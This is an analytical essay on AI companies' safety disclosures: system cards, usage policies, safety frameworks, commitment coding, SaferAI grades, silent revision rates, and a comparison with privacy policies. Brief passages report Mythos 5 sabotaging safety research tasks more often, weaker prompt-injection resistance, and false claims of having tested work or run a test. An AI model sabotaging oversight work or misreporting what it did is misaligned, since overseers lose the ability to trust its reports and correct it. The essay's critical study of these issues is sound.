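*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers wanted to know how far outsiders could verify what the companies reported, and they didn't test the models.

They concluded that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal tools, very large amounts of computing power or settings unavailable to customers. OpenAI and Google had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed more than either company about how its models compared with competitors' and whether test questions had leaked into the training data. However, it had stopped disclosing some details of such leaks.

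Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic reported declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". One example is the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The others are weaker protection against prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and poorer handling of conversations about self-harm.

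The June card's opening summary only partly supports this criticism. Anthropic mentions the decline on self-harm there, but leaves out the sevenfold increase and describes the model's alignment as "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8. On prompt injection, it calls Mythos 5 broadly comparable to earlier models and highlights its record result on one outside benchmark. Someone who read only the summary would get a better impression than the full results justify, at least on two of the three points. Whether that counts as "quiet" reporting is a matter of judgement, and Simula's published summary gives no scoring rules that another reader could apply.

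Simula also criticises a safeguard that made the model perform worse on certain advanced tasks without notifying the user. This seems to describe the version at launch. According to the card's changelog, by 11 June, two days after launch, Anthropic had replaced that safeguard with one that passes the request to another model. Anthropic's apps notify the user when this happens.

*Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, by Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, takes a more systematic approach. It lists every claim in the GPT-5 card, which OpenAI published in August 2025, and traces what supports it. The paper defines a claim as a statement about what the system can or can't do, or about a threat that OpenAI had reduced. Two readers marked the claims, then settled their differences with a third expert in about ten hours of meetings. The team found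 74 claims and inferred from them 22 requirements that OpenAI seemed to be trying to meet but had not stated as such.

Support was very uneven. Twenty-nine of the 74 claims, or 39%, concerned one requirement on chemical and biological risk (the paper gives "nearly 38%"). Fairness had one claim, a result on the BBQ benchmark, and OpenAI didn't define the term. The requirement on emotional dependence had no evidence yet, only a description of research that OpenAI intended to do. Statements such as "GPT-5 shall be fair" and promises of future research could apply to any model. Tracing the evidence reveals such statements even if no other company has used the same words.

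The researchers also diagrammed the argument on chemical and biological risk. The biological part relied on several kinds of test, while the chemical part relied on one assessment of whether the model crossed a threshold and on the safeguards. Half of all the evidence in the diagram concerned those safeguards, so the argument would be much weaker if they failed.

The researchers worded the 22 requirements themselves, and some look doubtful. One requires GPT-5 to show "little to no" chemical or biological capability. But according to the Future of Life Institute's table, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having High capability in this area, and in the card it mainly argues that the safeguards are good enough. Another requires GPT-5 to "maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope", although OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a danger in its Preparedness Framework. Other readers would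 probably have produced a different list. Khuu and colleagues don't report how often the first two readers agreed before their meetings, but they published their material with each claim linked to the original text, so others can check it.

The number of claims is also a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, since one good experiment can outweigh ten benchmark scores. The method would be more useful for comparing two successive system cards, because a researcher could list the claims that recur and check whether the evidence for each is new. Khuu and colleagues studied only one card, so nobody yet knows how well this would work.

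### Cards drafted with AI

Language models can now write much of a system card, which makes it more important to link claims to evidence. The most dangerous AI drafts are good enough to get past a busy editor but include some claims with little evidence. A company is unlikely to publish drafts that are obviously bad, and reliable ones would do little harm.

The model cards that Liu and colleagues generated partly shared this weakness. Judges found those by the best language models clearer and more objective than human-written ones, but the human-written cards often had better references. Those models date from 2024 and earlier. Today's are far more capable but still sometimes make unsupported claims. The June card's examples of Mythos 5's mistakes during work at Anthropic include a false claim that it had tested some work from end to end and a report of a security problem based on a test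 it had never run. Chemists who tried the model found that it presented made-up figures as confidently as those it had looked up.

Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but reviewers of its biological and chemical work still found precise-looking figures that were guesses. A language model can easily write a sentence like "We repeated the evaluation and found no significant change", and readers can't tell from the sentence whether anyone repeated the evaluation.

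The reply to this worry is that AI can also improve the evidence. It can repeat experiments, read far more transcripts than a human team could, and check every number in a card against the original results. Software should catch some of the kinds of errors that Anthropic corrected in the June card. For example, the summary contradicted the detailed section about alignment risk, and figures in three sections had the wrong model's name. Anthropic had also described a change to how it graded one test, but it hadn't yet made that change when it ran the test. A checker would need the company's records as well as the text to catch that error.

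The reply therefore works better for companies than for outsiders, who can use AI to find contradictions in a card but not to confirm that a test took place. How well it works also depends on who does the checking. In both Anthropic cards, the chapter on whether Claude is aligned includes a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". A critical review by the model could be useful, but the model has the same blind spots as the system under review. In June, Anthropic tested whether Claude favours itself when it grades, which is a related problem.

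### What companies forbid

Both Anthropic cards use the same sentence to refer readers to the company's usage policy. AI developers' usage policies cover similar harms, but when Kevin Klyman compared those of 30 developers in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), the number and type of restrictions varied widely. Klyman counted 127 distinct restrictions in all, though the total depends on how finely one divides the rules, since a ban on "weapons" could be one restriction or several. Some developers also used their policies to keep competitors or whole industries from using their models, and few disclosed much about enforcement. Many of the policies have changed since 2024.

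Two rules show how much policies can differ on the same subject. The table summarises four companies' policies at the end of 2025, with Meta represented by its policy for Llama 4 models.

| Company | Professional advice | Important decisions about people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved | No automated high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review |
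| Anthropic | In consumer products, a qualified professional must review advice in high-risk fields, and users must know that AI is involved | The same rule applies |
| Google | No misleading claims of expertise in fields such as health or law in order to deceive | No automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights without human supervision in high-risk fields |
| Meta | No unauthorised or unlicensed practice of a profession | No discrimination or other unlawful or harmful conduct in areas such as jobs, credit and housing |

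OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all restrict medical uses, but they might not make the same decision about a particular app. Suppose a startup builds one that suggests diagnoses to patients, with no doctor involved. OpenAI's rule on advice would probably forbid it. Anthropic's would require a professional to review each diagnosis and the app to disclose its use of AI. Google's decision would depend mainly on whether the app misled people about its expertise, and Meta's on whether the law treats the app as practising medicine without a licence.

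The rules also place much of the work on the customer, who has to find the professional or arrange the human review. De and colleagues see Google's policy as passing part of the burden of safety to users.

### Restrictions written to be copied

Some use restrictions are meant to be the same everywhere. Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, let people download and modify a model but forbid certain uses. Researchers proposed the idea in 2018. BLOOM, a language model from an international research project, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were released under such licences in 2022. Both licences forbid using the model to give medical advice or to make fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. They are stricter on the diagnosis app than any of the four company policies because they make no exception for apps that involve a doctor or disclose the use of AI.

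The licences also require anyone who shares the model, or a modified version of it, to pass on the same restrictions. A developer who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and publishes the result must therefore reproduce the list of forbidden uses. Matching text in these cases shows that the developer has at least formally followed the licence.

With standard terms, a company that uses ten models can read the restrictions once instead of reviewing ten custom policies that might conflict. But a general list can't cover every use, and a blanket ban on medical advice makes little sense for a model built for hospitals. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (2024), McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues recommend a compromise they call "standardized customization", in which developers choose from a common set of clauses to suit their models.

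McDuff and colleagues put adoption at about 40,000 software and model repositories by the end of 2023, including those under other licences with use restrictions, such as the one for Meta's Llama 2. Such terms had spread widely, but far fewer than 40,000 developers may have considered them. Anyone who modified one of these models and published the result had to keep its restrictions, so a single decision by the original developer could account for thousands of repositories. The figure doesn't show how many users read the terms or whether anyone enforced them.

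## Scoring commitments instead of words

To find out whether two companies have promised the same thing, someone has to list each company's commitments, describe them all in the same set of fields, and compare the entries. Social scientists call this content analysis, or coding. Here it can measure substantive differentiation, which is how much the commitments in companies' documents differ. Counting shared words can't show that.

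### What counts as a commitment

Zhu has published unusually detailed rules for coding safety frameworks. A sentence counts as a commitment if its subject is the company or someone in it and it either uses a verb such as "will", "intend" or "may" or describes a standing practice in the present tense. Definitions, descriptions of risks and reports of past tests don't count.

Conditional promises count as commitments, and safety frameworks contain many of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of these documents. Such commitments require a company to respond in a certain way if its model reaches a certain level of capability.

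Zhu looks at six features of each commitment:

- **Scope:** the models, risks or activities that it covers.
- **Trigger or threshold:** the event or test result that brings it into effect.
- **Actor:** who has to act, including any outside tester.
- **Strength:** how firmly the company binds itself.
- **Disclosure:** what the company will reveal, and to whom.
- **Consequence:** what the company has to do once the trigger occurs.

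Strength has four levels, from strongest to weakest: "must", "will" and "commit to"; "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to"; "may", "could" and "consider"; and "recommend" and "encourage". Zhu also puts present-tense statements such as "we test our models" in the top level. That is generous, since a company could later argue that it was only describing what it did at the time.

Lists need their own rule. Zhu treats a list after "including" as part of the commitment, so dropping an item changes what the company has promised, but treats a list after "for example" or "such as" as only an illustration. Lawyers draw this kind of distinction, but I doubt everyone who drafts a safety framework does.

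Zhu decided against coding only the verbs, although it would have been much quicker, because most of the important changes in these documents affected scope, actor or consequence.

### Two promises to stop development

Zhu designed the six fields for comparing versions of one company's framework, but they also work for comparing two companies. For example, one could apply them to the clauses METR extracted on when G42 and OpenAI would stop developing a model.

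Under G42's framework of February 2025, further development "must be paused" if the company can't achieve the level of security that a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if a model reaches Critical, the highest level of capability, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard".

The two clauses have 19 and 17 words. They share four individual words ("a", "security", "further" and "development") but no three-word shingles, so their Jaccard similarity is 0. Coding them gives a different picture:

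| Field | G42 | OpenAI | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Biological and cyber risks | Biological, chemical and cyber risks, and AI that improves itself | Partly |
| Trigger | G42 can't achieve the necessary level of security | A model is Critical and OpenAI hasn't specified good enough safeguards and security | No |
| Actor | Not named | Not named | Blank in both |
| Strength | Mandatory | Mandatory | Yes |
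| Disclosure | None | None | Blank in both |
| Consequence | Stop further development | Stop further development | Yes |

Both companies make the same main promise, to stop development if they can't protect a dangerous model well enough. Four of the six fields match, but two of those match only because both companies left them blank. Reporting blanks separately makes sense because two companies that had promised almost nothing would otherwise look nearly identical.

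The triggers could lead to different decisions. If a model is below OpenAI's Critical level but its developer can't secure the weights properly, G42's clause requires a pause and OpenAI's doesn't apply. If security is good but safeguards against misuse are inadequate, G42 only has to restrict the model's release, while OpenAI would have to stop developing a Critical model.

Scores also depend on how much of the surrounding text the coder reads. Read alone, OpenAI's clause seems to let development resume once the company has specified suitable safeguards, even if it hasn't put them in place. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development, which closes most of that gap. OpenAI also gives its leadership the final decision on accepting any remaining risk, so a coder who read the whole document would fill in the "actor" field.

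The table describes the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's clause may change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework.

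### Grading twelve frameworks

Coding shows where commitments differ, but not which are better. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in the study mentioned earlier, updated in 2026. The criteria come from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One is whether the company has set a maximum acceptable level of risk for each kind of danger, and another is whether a board committee oversees decisions about risk.

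SaferAI scores each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A framework gets 10% for barely acknowledging the subject, 50% for a reasonable treatment with important gaps, and 90% for a comprehensive one. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. SaferAI weighted the criteria by importance within four areas, which count equally toward the total.

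| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
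| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best of all twelve | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

These scores are for 2025 or earlier versions of the frameworks. Anthropic's score, for example, is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

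The bottom row is the most useful for measuring differences between companies. SaferAI calculated what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion:

ceiling = Σ w(i) × max s(i)

Here w(i) is the weight of criterion *i*, and max s(i) is the highest score any of the twelve companies got on it. The result is 54%, three times the median. If one company had the best commitments on every criterion, the ceiling would equal that company's score. The ceiling is 20 points above Anthropic's score, so the strongest commitments are spread across several companies.

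Some of the highest scores on individual criteria come from companies that rank low overall. Amazon names particular encryption standards in its framework and has the highest score for security measures. Naver promised to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold, and got 90% for the frequency of its evaluations. SaferAI regards five companies as leading in capabilities, but other companies had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria.

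Companies with similar totals can also score very differently on individual criteria. Anthropic and OpenAI are one point apart overall, but Anthropic got 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, and OpenAI got 0%. Anthropic got 10% for having a committee that advises management on risk, and OpenAI got 90%. Anthropic got 100% for the frequency of its evaluations, and OpenAI got 0%.

The forum post *All the labs AI safety plans* says the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar "bones", because all three companies promise to test for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards if they find any. That is a fair description of the outline, but the policies differ in details such as who decides, how often the company tests and what it has to do next.

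Companies can also be alike in what they leave out, which text-matching software can't detect. All twelve scored 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write, and none scored more than 10% for looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified.

SaferAI suggests that the gaps have different causes. In governance, the ceiling is 55 points above the median, and AI companies could copy the risk committees and internal auditors that other industries have long had. In risk analysis, the gap is only 22 points, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out how to meet some of the criteria.

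### How much the grades depend on the graders

The ranking depends on weights that SaferAI chose. Giving each area a quarter of the total is simple, but there is no particular reason why a board committee and safeguards should count in those proportions. If we leave out governance and count the other three areas equally, OpenAI overtakes Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind overtake G42, and Naver replaces Cohere in last place.

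The broader findings are more robust. Without governance, the ceiling is about 47%, still nearly three times the median of about 16%. No company scores above 50% in any area, so reweighting the four areas could not lift any company above 50% overall. I therefore trust the low scores and the spread of good practice more than the exact ranking.

Choosing the criteria is also weighting, because anything left off the list gets a weight of zero. SaferAI scored Google DeepMind and Meta one point apart, partly because Meta's framework explains in more detail how a model could lead to a catastrophe. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, covered more than published frameworks and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

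G42 placed third, but the study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. A company that takes advice from SaferAI will probably cover more of what SaferAI considers important. The score is therefore weaker evidence that G42 is ahead of Meta or Google DeepMind, although the advice doesn't make G42's commitments worse.

Individual scores also involve judgement. SaferAI gave xAI 50% for its policy on stopping development, although xAI wrote only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. G42 got 25%, although it wrote that development "must be paused". SaferAI also wanted companies to cover the withdrawal of models already in use, which may explain why xAI scored higher. Someone who cared most about firm wording would have scored G42 higher.

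Scoring errors also raise the ceiling. Suppose all twelve frameworks were identical and deserved 25% on every criterion, but the graders mistakenly gave 50% one time in ten. Each company would average about 27.5%. But on any one criterion, there would be a 72% chance that at least one company got 50%, so the ceiling would be about 43%. The companies would seem to have different strengths even though their frameworks were identical. SaferAI's checks should have reduced such errors, and a difference as large as 0% versus 90% is unlikely to be a mistake. Still, some of the 20-point gap between Anthropic and the ceiling probably comes from error.

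A high score also doesn't mean a commitment would work. For instance, the criteria test whether a company has set a threshold, but not whether the threshold is low enough to catch a dangerous model in time.

### When one word matters

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was assessing them, and both lost points for it. In its draft of February 2025, xAI promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. In August this became "we may notify". Google DeepMind had named three councils that could review its safety decisions, and replaced them with an "appropriate governance function".

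Changes like these barely affect a similarity score. A 9,000-word framework in which no three-word shingle repeats would have 8,998 shingles. Changing one "will" to "may" would replace three of them, so the two versions would share 8,995 of 9,001 distinct shingles, a Jaccard similarity of 0.9993. If the company weakened a hundred separate promises this way, the similarity would still be 0.94, and most people would consider the documents near-duplicates.

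Changes to numbers are just as easy to miss. When Microsoft switched from six-monthly to yearly discussions of its framework, the old and new sentences still shared 14 of 20 shingles, or 0.70. The change would barely affect the score for the whole document.

By 28 March 2025, Meta had replaced the file for its first framework with one that had a narrower scope, without giving it a new version number. The framework had applied to models that would match or exceed the most capable ones available. The edit removed "match or", among other words, so a model that only matched them was no longer covered. Zhu found nine replacements without a new version number across all the companies. Most involved spelling, links or formatting, and only Meta's affected its commitments.

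Marking every edit would still leave readers to work out which ones matter. Zhu counted 15 marked passages in one revision of Anthropic's policy. Six were editorial, such as a new date, and the other nine together made five real changes.

### Changes that companies don't mention

Zhu mainly wanted to know how many of these changes a reader could learn about from the company itself. Seven companies had published at least two versions of their frameworks. Zhu took twelve pairs of consecutive versions, traced each commitment from the earlier version to the later one, and then looked for new commitments. This produced 710 entries, each for a commitment that had stayed the same, become stronger, become weaker, disappeared, moved to another document, or appeared for the first time.

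A change is "material" if it affects at least one of the six fields. For each material change, Zhu then checked the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, and put the change into one of three groups:

- **Announced:** a reader of the account would know that this commitment had changed and in which direction.
- **Partly announced:** the company mentioned the commitment or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it.
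- **Silent:** the company didn't mention it even in general terms.

The "silent revision rate" comes in two forms:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account of the revision. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, was 64% (252 of 392). The lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, was 30%.

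In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" so that others could test its models more thoroughly. In the second version, from April 2025, outside evaluation is at OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI did not list this change among the twelve items in its changelog.

Google DeepMind partly announced a change to its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold had referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In September 2025 the company removed the example and the dates, leaving "from historical rates", and described its thresholds in general as "sharpened". It also changed the same sentence from covering a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate progress this much to covering only one that "has been used" to do so. Under a literal reading,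 a model could have the ability without crossing the threshold until someone had used it that way. The old and new sentences have a similarity of 0.52.

The other four pairs came from xAI, which published no account of its revisions, so Zhu left these pairs out of both rates. They contained 88 material changes. Counting those changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%.

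### Why long explanations don't help much

Companies that wrote more about their revisions weren't much better at identifying the changes:

| Revision | Words in the company's account | Separate items listed | Material changes | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,710 | 11 | 79 | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 3 | 86 | 67% |
| OpenAI, first version to 2 | 1,971 | 12 | 42 | 57% |
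| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 863 | 3 | 32 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 6 | 27 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 1,353 | 7 | 81 | 67% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 291 | 6 | 21 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 2,139 | 3 | 24 | 71% |

Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its policy, mostly to explain why it was loosening some of its promises. Google DeepMind covered a smaller revision in 358 words and had a lower strict rate. Across the eight revisions, the strict rate correlated more closely with the number of separate items a company listed than with the length of its account, though eight cases are too few to establish this.

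A redline is a copy of the new version with every edit marked. Anthropic has published one for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, which had the most material changes of any revision Zhu traced. For the small revision that followed, Zhu compared the redline with Anthropic's written summaries. The redline showed all five material changes, while the summaries clearly identified only three.

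California's law requires a justification and the EU Code requires a changelog, but a company could meet either requirement with a general explanation that leaves out many individual changes. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's law took effect and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but they show no sign of improvement. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction, so that readers could check the list against the text.

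### Weaker commitments and new ones

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, of which 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. If a change made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as a weakening. Leaving out those mixed cases lowers the share to 70%.

The 75% leaves out 173 new commitments, about a third of which came from Meta's 2026 revision, so it doesn't show that the frameworks became weaker overall. Weaker, removed or relocated commitments make up about 48% of all material changes when the new ones are included. Both percentages count all commitments equally, so a promise to discuss the framework once a year counts the same as a promise not to release a dangerous model.

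Tracing can also make a change look larger than it was. In its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever it couldn't meet its safety requirements in time. Zhu matched this to a promise in version 2.0 to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", which is clearly weaker. But METR's extracts from version 2.2 show that Anthropic still had a narrower commitment to pause training until it had the right security in place. A reader who looked only at the matched passages would think Anthropic had given up pausing altogether.

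Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. Under the strict standard, 70% of the changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment were silent, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. The pattern held in seven of the eight revisions, though some of those seven strengthened only two or four commitments.

Under the lenient standard, the difference almost disappears, at 33% against 30%. Companies were about as likely to leave out a stronger commitment altogether as a weaker one. But when they mentioned a weaker commitment, they were more likely to describe it in general terms that didn't make the direction of the change clear. Zhu sees the pattern as consistent with decoupling and doesn't claim that anyone hid the changes on purpose. The people who write a changelog may be most interested in what they have added.

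### Checking the coding

Zhu did the first round of coding with a Claude model, then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually. Zhu also checked a sample of 45 from the other 466 and changed one. Software confirmed that the quotations matched the documents, but that doesn't show whether the codes were right.

To test the coding, Zhu had the model repeat the whole task three times without seeing the earlier codes. The results were compared using Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between coders:

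α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three runs agreed closely on whether a change was material (0.92 to 0.94) and on what had happened to the commitment (0.90 to 0.91). They agreed less on whether the company had announced the change (0.76 to 0.80 for the entries where all three answers were possible).

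The runs' codes also differed from Zhu's on 249 entries, mostly because the runs used "partly announced" far more often. Zhu reread all 249, had new copies of the model code them without seeing the existing codes, and then settled the remaining differences. This lowered the strict rate from 67% to 64% and the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. The strict rate is therefore more reliable than the lenient rate, which depends heavily on how specific a general remark must be to count as a mention.

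Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 entries. They agreed with Zhu on which changes were material, but alpha for announcements was only about 0.6, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff recommends for even tentative conclusions. Using their codes would have made little difference to the strict rate on that sample, lowering it from 58% under Zhu's codes to 52% or 55%.

The main weakness is that no person other than Zhu coded any of the entries. Zhu also wrote the rules, had a hypothesis about the answer and settled the disputes. All the other coders were versions of Claude, so they could agree because they shared a misreading. Anthropic makes Claude, and its policy accounts for 165 of the 392 changes behind the headline rates. Anthropic's strict rates are close to those of the other companies, which gives no reason to suspect favouritism but doesn't rule it out. Zhu has published the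 sample of 50 with its instructions, so someone else could do the human check fairly quickly.

The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divided the text. If a company describes a change to a whole section in one line, splitting that section into more commitments increases the number of changes that the line doesn't clearly identify. Counting by section lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Nobody seems to have calculated the same rate for, say, airlines' safety manuals or banks' risk policies, so 64% could be typical of corporate documents.

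Zhu's published coding would also help anyone who wanted to compare companies with one another. It sorts the commitments into nine categories, such as testing methods, outside involvement and security, and includes the original text of each commitment. They would still have to match commitments between companies, as in the example of G42 and OpenAI. The data doesn't include the five companies with only one version of their framework, one of which is G42.

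## What happened with privacy policies

Companies have published privacy policies for about thirty years, and researchers have collected more than a million of them. Their history resembles that of AI safety documents. Websites first published policies mostly by choice, then laws began to require them, and at each stage someone measured what the companies had written.

### From voluntary statements to legal duties

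In the mid-1990s, US policymakers decided against regulating most online data practices directly. Under the compromise they reached, websites would disclose what they did with personal data, mostly voluntarily, and the Federal Trade Commission would act against inaccurate disclosures (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021, *Privacy Policies over Time*). California's ban on false statements about a company's own safety framework works on much the same principle.

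Surveys between 1998 and 2000 found that American websites were quickly adopting privacy policies, but that the policies were often incomplete. Congress passed a children's privacy law in 1998. In 2004, a California law began requiring commercial websites to post a policy, and it soon became a national rule in practice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, went further by specifying what companies had to tell people. California's Consumer Privacy Act followed in 2020.

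Amos and colleagues collected 1,071,488 English-language privacy policies from the Internet Archive's copies of more than 130,000 websites. They chose sites that had ranked among the 100,000 most popular at some point between 2009 and 2019, and used up to two snapshots of each per year. The median policy grew from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019. They describe this as a doubling, but it is an increase of 74%.

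*Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (Wagner, 2022) found faster growth. The average length of the 56,416 policy texts it studied quadrupled between 2000 and 2021. Wagner's collection has more of the most popular websites, whose policies tend to be longer, and Wagner also followed links from short summaries to the full text.

Some of the added text was vague. In Amos and colleagues' collection, the share of policies containing "may include" rose by up to 24 percentage points, and the share containing "may collect" rose by up to 22. They suggest that policies may be getting more ambiguous, but longer policies are also more likely to contain any common phrase.

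Industry programmes grew alongside the laws. In 2016 the legal scholar Florencia Marotta-Wurgler examined nearly 250 privacy policies for claims that they complied with regulations or voluntary programmes, and Amos and colleagues tracked such claims over time. Mentions of the Network Advertising Initiative, a trade group, rose about fourfold in ten years. Mentions of TrustArc and the Better Business Bureau, which websites cite to vouch for their own practices, hardly changed. A mention usually means that the company has some relationship with the programme, but it doesn't show that the programme restrains the company.

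### Longer policies after the GDPR

*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018, later extended to May 2019) is the best test of how a disclosure law changes text. It compared earlier and later versions of 6,278 privacy policies, from websites popular in the EU and from a worldwide set. The researchers used software to label each passage by subject and detail, and checked the labels against seven requirements from the British regulator's GDPR guidance. They also measured how specific the policies were.

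| Measure | EU set | Worldwide set |
|---|---|---|
| Average words, before and after | 1,936 to 2,621 | 1,709 to 2,140 |
| Policies newly meeting a requirement (average of seven) | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Policies no longer meeting it | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Policies that became more specific (average) | 25.2% | 19.4% |
| Policies that became less specific (average) | 22.7% | 17.8% |

Coverage clearly improved. Many more companies mentioned how long they kept data, for example, and how users could see or correct it. But more than 58% of the policies that improved their coverage of data retention were still not fully specific about it. The sentences were also no simpler, and about 11% were still in the passive voice.

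Specificity itself hardly moved on balance, and the reason lies partly in how Linden and colleagues measured it. For most questions they used:

specificity = 1 − (vague passages on a subject / all passages on that subject)

Suppose a policy has ten passages about sharing data and eight are specific, for a score of 0.8. If the company keeps all ten and adds five vague ones, the score falls to 8/15, or 0.53, although readers have lost no information. In a similar example from the paper, the Human Rights Campaign, an American advocacy group, added a clause about sharing "personal information" during a reorganisation without saying which information. Some of the policies that became "less specific" had probably kept their specific passages and added vague ones.

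The figures also depend on the software, whose answers on the seven requirements differed from those based on experts' labels 21% of the time. The experts differed from one another 19% of the time. Nobody checked the specificity scores by hand, so the 2.5-point balance in favour of EU policies becoming more specific is too small to rely on.

An earlier law had a similar effect. Linden and colleagues describe a 2007 study of 24 documents from nine healthcare websites, which found that a US health privacy law had made the policies more descriptive but harder to read.

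Wagner is more critical of the recent laws and concludes that they led to "more bloated privacy policies" describing more invasive practices, without substantially improving users' privacy. The claim about the policies fits the other evidence, but the claim about users' privacy is harder to establish from text. A company that lists more data than before may be collecting more, or it may only be disclosing what it already collected, as the GDPR was meant to make it do.

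This suggests checking how precise a safety framework's commitments are, as well as which topics it covers. California requires large developers to cover ten topics, and they will probably do so, as websites did with data retention under the GDPR. But the GDPR experience gives much less reason to expect precise commitments on each topic.

### Policies in 2026

*Decoding the Legalese* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the privacy policies of 10,000 websites, including those of many large public companies. It used GPT-5.1 to extract each statement about a data practice and link it to the kinds of data it governs. About half the practices applied to all the data a company collected. Of those tied to particular data, 56.5% were under-specified, meaning GPT-5.1 couldn't identify exactly which data they covered.

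Tang and colleagues then scored each policy for completeness and transparency. The completeness score depends mostly on whether a policy covers six practices, such as retention and sharing, for every kind of data the company collects. The transparency score is higher when the wording is clear and statements are limited to particular data. The correlation between the two scores was −0.1, so a policy's completeness barely predicted its transparency.

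The definitions explain some of this. A statement covering all data raises the completeness score, because it fills in that practice for everything the company collects. But it gets only 0.2 for scope in the transparency score, compared with 0.5 for an under-specified statement and 1 for a specific one. So "We delete all your data after 30 days" scores lower for scope than a promise about an unclear subset of the data. When the researchers showed pairs of statements to 50 people with relevant expertise, this ranking got the least support.

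The scores are still useful for finding changes worth reading. TikTok's 2026 policy scored lower than its 2024 policy on transparency and user protection, and the researchers traced most of the drop to one edit. The 2024 policy limited other companies in TikTok's group to remote access on an "as needed" basis, and the 2026 policy leaves out that limit.

### How much websites copy

Nobody seems to know what share of website policies come from templates, even though researchers' collections of policies are very large. Most researchers treated copies as clutter to remove. Amos and colleagues dropped 61,220 policies because two or more sites linked to the same page. They also removed 24,289 snapshots belonging to companies that manage unused web addresses, including a GoDaddy policy that appeared for 7,092 domains. In both cases, one document served many sites. They didn't count how often one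 company had pasted another's text into its own page.

Srinath and colleagues searched for near-duplicates in PrivaSeer, their collection of 1,005,781 policies, but compared only policies from the same domain. Most of these duplicates were harmless, such as regional versions of a website with the same English policy. They didn't compare policies across domains because they had noticed policies from separate organisations that were nearly identical except for the name. PrivaSeer therefore still contains policies copied between companies, but the number of duplicates removed can't be used to estimate how common that copying is.

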